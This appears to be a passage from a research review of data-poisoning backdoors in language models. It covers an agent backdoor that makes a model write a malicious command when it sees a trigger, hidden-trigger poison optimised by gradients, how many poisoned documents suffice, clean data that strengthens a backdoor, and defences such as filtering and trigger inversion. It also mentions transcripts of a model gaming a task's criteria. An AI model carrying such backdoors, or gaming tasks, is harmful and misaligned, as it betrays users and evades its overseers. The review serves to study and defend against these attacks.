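With the ordinary string, the largest model wrote the malicious command in about half of all attempts. With the rare string, it did so in 1.8% of attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, roughly 40% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, and further attempts on the others would probably have produced few additional successes.

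Success rates varied widely between runs with the same model and trigger. They ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, and from 3.8% to 20.0% for the largest model with the rare string. Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but this is weak evidence about much larger models because only three sizes were tested and the largest was small by current standards.

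The poison clearly caused the behaviour, since models trained without it never wrote the command, with or without a trigger. After the later training, the poisoned models never wrote it in response to ordinary command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Clean training didn't remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor easier to activate. For the ordinary string, the largest model's success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after training on example requests, and 92.7% at the end. The researchers explain that a model that has only been pretrained hasn't yet learned the agent's conversation format, and that once it has, it can act on what it learned from the poisoned documents.

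### Stating the rule or showing the behaviour

The wording of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as the trigger. Some models learned from documents showing conversations in which the agent responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others, including all those in the table, learned from ordinary prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact.

With the ordinary string, the largest model reached 92.7% after reading statements of the rule and 3.2% after reading examples of the behaviour. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. The researchers suggest that examples teach a habit of responding, which later clean conversations overwrite, while statements teach a belief that those conversations never contradict. They didn't test this explanation separately. The examples also used different conversation formats from the agent's own, which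 may have made them harder to transfer.

The backdoor also generalised to new file paths. After the first stage of clean training, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% on paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that did. Other backdoors generalise less. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) hypothesised that a model trained to respond to a citation of one section of a technical standard would respond to any citation with the same structure, but the results pointed to narrower generalisation. A likely reason for the difference is that the agent study varied the paths in its poisoned documents, whereas the citation was always the same.

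### Two triggers tested on different prompts

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is weaker evidence than it looks that ordinary strings make better triggers than rare ones, because *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested them on different kinds of request. The ordinary strings appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a program is a plausible response. That response is not plausible for the tasks that contained the rare string, such as listing files or checking disks. The researchers had kept download and install requests out of the rare-string tasks because such requests might have activated the backdoor on their own.

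The triggers also differed in position. The ordinary string was part of the user's request, while the rare string came in a separate block of text after the request. Position seems to matter little, because the rare string worked on 12.5% of prompts when the researchers put it at a random point in the request.

The effect of the request is harder to rule out. A setup request can't be enough on its own, since the unpoisoned models never produced the command, but it could make a learned backdoor much easier to activate. The study also didn't test the ordinary-string models on setup requests without the company's name, so it can't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the name.

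Two tests would separate these effects. One would put the rare string into the setup requests, and the other would replace the company's name in those requests with a different name. Without these tests, the result shows that an ordinary string can be a powerful trigger, but not that it is nine times as powerful as a rare one.

An ordinary trigger still has a practical advantage, because the victim supplies it. An operator can't remove normal file paths from requests without making the agent less useful, so they would have to check the agent's commands instead.

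### When the agent backdoor fades

A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 short documents. The researchers then tried smaller amounts on the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger and doing one training run per amount.

| Poisoned share of tokens | Documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
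| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. The rate was lower with twenty times as many documents, which the researchers attribute to chance differences between single runs. The first row shows the best of the three runs at that amount, so it overstates the typical result.

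Tests with fewer poisoned documents give no evidence that the ordinary string needs less poison. With 2,500 documents, it had no effect on the two smaller models by the end of training, and nobody tested that amount on the largest. With 250, neither trigger made any model produce the command, although Souly and colleagues planted simpler backdoors with that many.

### Triggers that the training text never contains

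In all these attacks, the poisoned text contains the trigger or something very like it, so an auditor who knew the trigger could search for it. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, showed that an attack can work without the trigger appearing in the poisoned text. They added 50 examples to the training set of a classifier that judges whether a text is positive. The classifier then frequently labeled texts containing the name of a fictional spy as positive, although none of the 50 examples mentioned that name.

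Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, extended the idea to pretraining. Their "attacker" is the owner of a dataset who wants to find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. A model that has learned from the dataset should associate the prompt with the response, even though the dataset does not contain the prompt.

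Training on a text moves the model's weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. Bouaziz and colleagues look for poisoned texts that would move the weights in the same direction as training on the secret itself. They maximise

cos(∇L_secret, Σ ∇L_poison)

where ∇L_secret is the gradient for the secret response given the secret prompt, and the sum adds up the gradients for the poisoned texts. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

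Gradient descent cannot adjust words in tiny steps because they are discrete, so the method temporarily replaces each token of a poisoned text with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The model receives the average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, which gradient descent can adjust. At the end, the method draws actual tokens from the probabilities. The owner needs a trained surrogate model for this, but not the model under suspicion.

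The poisoned texts made up 0.003% of the training tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues measured success as the share of the secret response's tokens that were among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. For responses of five tokens, this share was 20% for a model with 135 million weights, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. Random guessing would score about 0.04%. Further training on a billion clean tokens left all three figures unchanged.

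This standard is much easier to meet than the ones used for other backdoors, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever producing it. A top-20 ranking is enough for a dataset owner, who only needs statistical evidence, but an attacker who wants a particular command or answer needs the model to write it. Putting the secret directly into the training data also worked better than the indirect method.

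The secret isn't completely absent from the data either. The paper's sample of poisoned text doesn't contain the trigger, but it repeats short runs of tokens from the response, which is at the end of the secret sequence. A simpler method that planted pairs of tokens from the prompt and response gave far weaker evidence of the secret, so the paper's method does more than scatter such pieces.

In a separate test, Bouaziz and colleagues kept the number of poisoned tokens the same and enlarged the 360-million-parameter model's training set from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens. The scores were 25%, 25% and 20%. They conclude that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. The initial 25% is well below the 80% that a model of the same size scored at the same poison fraction in the earlier test, so results evidently vary considerably with the secret or the run.

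The optimised texts don't contain the trigger, but they read as gibberish, and an ordinary filter for low-quality text caught all of them. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't try to make the texts look natural, so it is unknown how much strength the method would lose if they did.

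## Does more clean data dilute a backdoor?

Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples usually weakens the backdoor far less than you would expect from the smaller poison fraction. In some experiments, the backdoor became stronger. Clean data does weaken a backdoor when the model trains on it after the poison, or when no feature separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

### Budgets stated as fractions

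For years, researchers mostly reported the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models that learn to match pictures with captions. They reported that an attacker could plant a patch trigger by poisoning 0.01% of a dataset, or 300 of 3 million pairs. With a dataset ten times larger, the attacker would need 3,000 poisoned pairs if the required share stays constant, but still only 300 if the required number does.

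In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch and set the amount of poison as a fraction of the pretraining data, starting with 0.1%. Three of their attacks were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. After pretraining, the models received the usual chatbot training. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it had a measurable effect even with only 0.001% poison. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive this training.

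Zhang and colleagues tested models with 600 million to 7 billion weights but trained them all on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results can't show whether an attacker would still need 0.1% of a larger dataset. Developers normally use more data for larger models, and Anthropic calls it unrealistic to assume that the amount of poisoned data grows in proportion to the dataset. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team later used.

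A fraction is a sensible measure of another kind of harm, the general damage that bad data does to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones by their perplexity on clean text, which measures how badly a model predicts the text. The relative increase was roughly

Cε^a

where ε is the poison fraction, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that a smooth training problem would normally give a = 2. The poison shifts the best weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the best weights the loss grows with the square of the shift. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. With any positive exponent, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general damage as the dataset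 grows. Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether a trigger works, and that doesn't have to follow the same law.

### The same count in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues held the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using a given amount of computation well. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that number of tokens. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They ran every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

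The backdoor was the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model's training data contained about one poisoned document per billion tokens. The backdoor developed at a similar pace in all the models. At any point in training, its strength depended mostly on how many poisoned documents the model had processed, and with 500 documents the results for different model sizes overlapped throughout.

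In the main comparison, the number of weights and the amount of clean data both grew about twentyfold. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a rare pattern, which could hide an effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data varied only the amount of clean data, but they covered just a fourfold range and the two smallest models. On the flatter of the budget curves described earlier, a fourfold dilution multiplies the required trigger strength by only about 1.4, a change these runs could miss. The 72 models therefore show that an attacker doesn't need more documents for a larger model trained in the usual proportion, at least up to 13 billion weights, but they are weaker evidence that clean data has no effect of its own.

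### One model, different mixtures

To test different mixtures with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point, adding poisoned text. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even though those with a lower share had trained on more clean text by then. The model's size was the same in every run, so it can't explain the result.

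They also tested the effect of clean data that comes before the poison. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of ordinary pretraining and trained each version on batches of only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, all three reached a high success rate after four batches, so four times as much earlier clean training made no visible difference.

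Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Part of the reason may be that poisoned examples are less effective when they are concentrated in a few batches. When poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, the model needed more of them at the higher percentages. Souly and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one update however many poisoned examples it contains. It made little difference whether poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth.

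### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning experiments cover the widest range of clean data amounts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They repeated the language switch on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%.

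They then searched for simple formulas that fit the results. For Llama, the attack success rate was approximately

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for 80% success gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. By this formula, dilution has an effect, but a hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker only four more examples. Other formulas could fit the same results, so the four is more an indication of scale than a law.

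The learning rate mattered much more. On GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,000 training examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number needed in one training run therefore doesn't predict the number needed in another with different settings, even if neither depends much on the amount of clean data.

In the Llama datasets, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal, for every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer. The clean data they increased a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. Their result shows that unrelated clean data barely dilutes the backdoor, but they always kept the closely matching clean examples equal in number to the poisoned ones.

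### Clean data after the poison

Clean training weakens a backdoor more when no further poison follows. After the German backdoor in Pythia reached almost 100% success, Souly and colleagues trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. The speed depended on how they planted the backdoor. One version faded faster than another at first but worked more often than the other after 3,000 steps, so a single rate of decay can't describe how the backdoors faded.

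The backdoor faded more in Llama. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Clean data before the poison also had some effect, unlike in Pythia. When all the poison came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not, and the attack needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

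Clean examples that directly contradict the backdoor weaken it fastest. Training the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%. Similar training cut the success rate in Pythia almost to zero.

When poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, each is followed by clean data and usually by more poison. The backdoor can still grow if the model forgets little between one poisoned document and the next. The largest model trained on an average of a billion tokens between poisoned documents, so forgetting during pretraining must have been slow.

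### How far the constant count extends

In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on partly harmful data, and the larger models learned the harmful behaviour more readily. This makes it more plausible that model size offset some dilution in the 72 pretraining runs. It also suggests that the offset could continue above 13 billion weights, though the study tested fine-tuning, not pretraining from scratch.

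A less formal test in 2026 suggested the same thing. Digital Trends reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned fine-tuning examples to make an open model reliably write code with a serious security flaw, and that she found larger models easier to compromise. The report doesn't mention any test that varied the amount of clean data.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour. Writing gibberish or changing language takes little learning, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Complex behaviours apparently do need more. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* failed to plant a backdoor with 250 documents, and even 50,000 gave success rates of only 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in single runs of its three model sizes. The rates don't follow the poison count or the poison fraction, but with one run each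 they may mostly reflect chance.

The results of Bouaziz and colleagues and of *SilentCall*, described earlier, also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the training data. The evidence that the minimum number stays roughly constant within one setting is much better than the evidence for any particular value.

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

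In all these experiments, adding clean data either weakened the backdoor or made no difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until clean ones were added. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself by training on output that seems unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request came from a user with the same first name, which was the trigger. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the model continued similar lists for users with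 other names or no name, without the instruction to answer in German.

They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, it never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question included the trigger name, and never when the question included another name or no name. For a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned lists.

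The effect isn't limited to subliminal learning. In a second experiment, each poisoned example paired a request for a bird species with a name that went out of use after the 19th century. Earlier work found that such names can make a model adopt a 19th-century persona in general. In a third experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits. The poisoned images showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and were labeled 7.

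| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Success without them | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German replies, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits labelled 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The persona figures are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from related runs with Gemma that the judge model had counted as successes, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. The rest often contained scraps of old-fashioned language, which also appeared only with the trigger name.

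The digit figures cover only test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never carried the patch in training. The network almost always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the added clean data. But without the clean data, it also labelled 83.5% of the *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to associate the label with the digits themselves, which is not a backdoor. Adding clean images of 0 to 4 corrected that mistake, tied the label to the patch and made the patch work on other digits too.

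### More data or more training?

In the German and persona experiments, the models went through the training set a fixed number of times, so adding clean examples also added training steps. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the extra steps caused the effect. They trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture required, and it still never answered in German. With 100,000 different poisoned lists and 7,820 steps, the rate of German answers never rose above 4.0%, and these answers were about as common with names the model hadn't seen in training.

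They made these checks only at the two ends of the curve, with no clean data and with the most clean data. The digit experiment avoids the problem because every run had 1,500 steps, so the added clean images displaced poisoned ones. The network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean digits and only about eight times with all 9,000, yet the backdoor became stronger.

The results were similar when the total size of the dataset was fixed. With a total of 30,000 lists, the German backdoor failed when none or all of them were poisoned, and its average success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, poisoning 30% of the lists gave an average success of only 36.7%, and the peak came when 35% were poisoned, so the exact best proportion is uncertain.

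Another experiment used transcripts in which a model games a task's criteria, each with an instruction that openly asks for this. Developers add such instructions to keep bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the instruction present, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. The rate stayed near its original level under an ordinary instruction. Each run had the same number of steps, but Clarke and colleagues report the best of five checkpoints, which raises all the fine-tuned rates a little.

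### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Every poisoned list contains both the trigger name and the task of continuing numbers. If the training set has nothing else, the trait could belong to either of them. Suppose that each poisoned example shows an amount θ of the trait, and that the model attributes t of it to the task and g to the trigger. Apart from random noise, training minimises

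n_p(θ − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait, so any part of the trait that the model attaches to the task adds to this error. The number q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are penalties for changing the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name and can therefore attach a trait to the task with smaller changes.

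Setting the derivatives to zero gives n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g. Writing everything in terms of g and dividing by θ gives the share of the trait that goes to the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The everyday test questions contain the name but no number task, so only this share can affect the answers. Take the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples. Without clean data,

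L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

The penalty for attributing the trait to the trigger is thirty times the penalty for attributing it to the task, so almost all of the trait is attributed to the task. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, this ratio falls from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 0.76. The table also covers clean data that only slightly resembles the task.

| Clean examples | Same task, q = 1 | Slight resemblance, q = 0.1 | Unrelated, q = 0 |
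|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here and would be 0.25 with only 500 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples therefore limits L, and the amount of matching clean data determines how close L gets to that limit. L is a share of the trait's strength, not a success rate, so its closeness to the measured 72.0% is a coincidence of the chosen constants.

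Measurements inside the network fit this account. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which Qwen3-8B's internal state moves when someone tells it to answer in German. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, the state moved slightly in that direction whichever name the question contained, but not enough to change the answers. In a model trained on the mixture, it moved about six times as far for the trigger name and hardly at all for other names. They compared only one model of each kind.

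The regression gives L ≈ 0.03 for poison alone, however many examples there are, but Gemma began to learn the backdoor at around 50,000 such examples and reached 100% at 200,000. The regression also has no term for the training algorithm. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual adaptive algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight, with plain gradient descent, Gemma never learned the German backdoor.

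### The clean data has to resemble the poison

The regression predicts that unrelated data won't help, and most of the experimental results are consistent with this. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, German replies fell to 0%. Replacing half lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Unrelated data therefore weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it while enough matching examples remained.

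For the bird names, the backdoor was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. With 4% of the examples poisoned, Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 60.1% of answers when the clean examples gave modern names for the same birds, and in about 40% when they named other birds. Using general instructions as the clean examples had almost no effect. For the digits, replacing the clean images of 0 to 4 with 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the backdoor's success rate to 6.2%.

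The transcripts were a partial exception. Adding a common set of general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, between the 6.7% for poison alone and the 15.7% for matching data. With school mathematics problems, the rate was 6.0%. A broad instruction dataset may contain enough similar tasks to provide some contrast, though Clarke and colleagues didn't directly measure how similar the tasks were.

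The trigger is also necessary. When the training data contained no names, the rate of German replies fell to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

### When dilution weakens, spares or strengthens a trigger

The effect of adding clean data depends most on whether the model can distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. If it can't, clean examples of the same task contradict the poison. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of subliminal learning without triggers, in which a trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher that lacked it. With a trigger, the same kind of clean data shows only that the trait doesn't apply to the task in general, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation.

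The regression formula may also explain why Souly and colleagues found an almost constant count. Once the matching clean data is plentiful, c/(a + q·n_c) is close to zero, and L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining dataset contains billions of words of ordinary text that continues normally without the trigger, so it probably passes that point long before any poison is added. In the Llama experiments, refusals of harmful requests without the trigger played the same role. This link between the two studies is tentative, because nobody has fitted the formula to either set of results and it leaves out the forgetting that Souly and colleagues observed.

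By the same reasoning, clean data should strengthen a trigger mainly in narrow fine-tuning sets, where matching examples are scarce. It also helps only when the number of poisoned examples falls within a certain range. Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Without clean data, even 100,000 poisoned lists were too few. Gemma needed clean data to learn the backdoor when there were between a few thousand and about 50,000 poisoned lists.

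If the poison works well by itself, clean data mostly makes the backdoor more precise. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on every kind of prompt. When they added a trigger to the risky examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions without it, the model remained misaligned only on prompts with the trigger. Unrelated clean data was enough to restrict the misalignment this way because the model had already learned the behaviour and only had to learn when not to show it.

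Even matching clean data can weaken a backdoor when there is too much of it. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128, the best success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The decline began when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With the same 500 lists, larger batches helped and smaller ones prevented the backdoor altogether. But backdoors don't always need one poisoned example per batch, since 1,500 poisoned lists still worked with about one in every two batches, and the 250 documents in the largest pretrained model's data were spread far more thinly. The number lists carry only a faint trace of German, whereas each of those documents showed the gibberish outright. A faint signal may need more poisoned examples in each update to stand out from the noise.

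## What can defenders do when few poisoned examples suffice?

A low poison count is the biggest problem for defences that search the training data. It has less effect on defences that examine the finished model, and none on those that limit what the model can do. All three kinds have other weaknesses, and researchers have tested some kinds far more thoroughly than others.

### Filtering the training data

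In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor and 100 were too few. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have left 100 and stopped the attack. If the attacker plants N documents, the filter must remove a fraction 1 − 100/N of them to leave 100, so the share it has to catch grows with N.

| Documents planted | Share the filter must remove |
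|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. The table supports this only for attackers who plant many more documents than they need. In the paper's runs with a rare string as the trigger, cutting the poison to a tenth nearly disabled the backdoor. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents would have had the same effect, until the attacker planted ten times as many.

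Filters also flag clean documents, which makes the poisoned ones hard to find. Suppose a filter checks a billion documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It raises a million false alarms, and if it also catches 150 of the 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 6,700 is poisoned. A developer who discards everything flagged loses only 0.1% of the data, but never learns that an attack took place. Reading the flagged documents to find the poisoned ones would take about 16,700 hours at one minute each, or some eight years of one person's work. To reduce the false alarms to a thousand, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in a million.

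How much poison a filter catches also depends on what the poison looks like. A quality filter easily catches gibberish, such as the texts that Bouaziz and colleagues computed. But the agent study's most effective documents resembled forum answers and technical notes. According to the paper, a filter would probably find little to detect in them, although the study didn't test one. Souly and colleagues point out one advantage for defenders, who can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

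### Looking for statistical traces

A filter of this kind judges each document separately. Another approach looks for something that the poisoned examples have in common. The best-known early method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every example in a class, record the network's internal representation, a list of numbers from one of its later layers.
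3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most, and score each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction.
4. Discard the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

The method relies on the network learning to represent the trigger strongly, which moves the poisoned examples away from the others in their class. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and d the distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. When ε is small, this addition can disappear among the ordinary differences between images. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

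d ≥ σ√(6/ε)

where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The distance has to be at least 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is. For 250 documents among a billion, it would have to be about 4,900σ. The method may still work at shorter distances, since the proof gives a sufficient condition and not a necessary one, but a small poison fraction clearly makes detection harder.

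In experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images made up 0.5% of the training set but about 5% of the target class, so searching one class at a time made them much easier to find. In most tests, fewer than ten poisoned images remained after filtering. In one attack, 57 of the 250 remained, but retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the clean-model baseline of 1.2%. A filter can therefore work without removing every poisoned example, whether the examples are images or documents. When the same attack used 500 poisoned images, only seven remained.

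Pretraining text has no class labels, so a developer would need another way to divide it into groups where the poison is less rare. The developer must also guess the number of poisoned examples, because the method discards 1.5 times that number from every class. If the guess is 250 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the method discards 3,750 images, nearly all of them clean.

Some attackers design triggers to avoid detection. In most tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral method found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800.

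Researchers have since applied the method to models that analyse program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that all its attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires more than twice as much distance at 1% as at 5%.

### Running trigger optimisation in reverse

A defender who has the finished model can search for the trigger instead of the poison. An attacker who optimises a trigger limits its size and maximises its effect. The defender demands the effect and minimises the size. Most such searches for image classifiers build on Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019. As Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, it takes a set of clean images x and a possible target class t, and looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

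Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the pattern makes the classifier f assign the images to class t. The second term adds up the values of the mask, so it is small when the trigger is small. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The defender repeats the search for each class. Making a network classify many different images as birds normally takes a large change, but a small one is enough if a backdoor targets that class. If one class needs an exceptionally small trigger, the defender suspects that the class is the target of a backdoor.

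The search often gets stuck because it adjusts m and p together and their effects multiply, so it returns a trigger that changes many pixels slightly. On one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse's trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and made the network classify planes as dogs 66% of the time. Tao and colleagues replaced the mask with two numbers for each pixel, one for brightening it and one for darkening it. They passed each number through an S-shaped curve that is flat near "no change" and near "maximum change", so most pixels end up either unchanged or changed by the maximum amount. Their trigger changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time. On ImageNet, their search was about twice as fast as Neural Cleanse.

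However, that CIFAR-10 network had no planted backdoor. A small trigger can come from a natural backdoor, so finding a small trigger shows that the model has a weakness but doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it.

The objective depends on how strongly the finished model responds to the trigger, not on the number of poisoned examples, so a backdoor planted with three images could be as easy to find as one planted with 3,000. In practice, using few poisoned examples can still help the attacker. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CSO-LLM* that a lightly poisoned model can have an effective backdoor whose signal is too weak to stand out from the ordinary features of its classes.

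### Recovering triggers from language models

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers, and gradient-based searches have done poorly at finding the right one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes an earlier competition in which such searches had a recall of about 0.16, similar to sampling sentences at random. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Three gradient-based methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

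Hughes and colleagues also added about 24,000 candidate strings to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the strings by success rate. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but they had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test shows only that a trigger stands out once someone tries it. A defender could try every individual token in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

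Other researchers have narrowed the search by using traces the backdoor leaves in the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations. It looks for recurring strings in these continuations, then tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as making its output more predictable.

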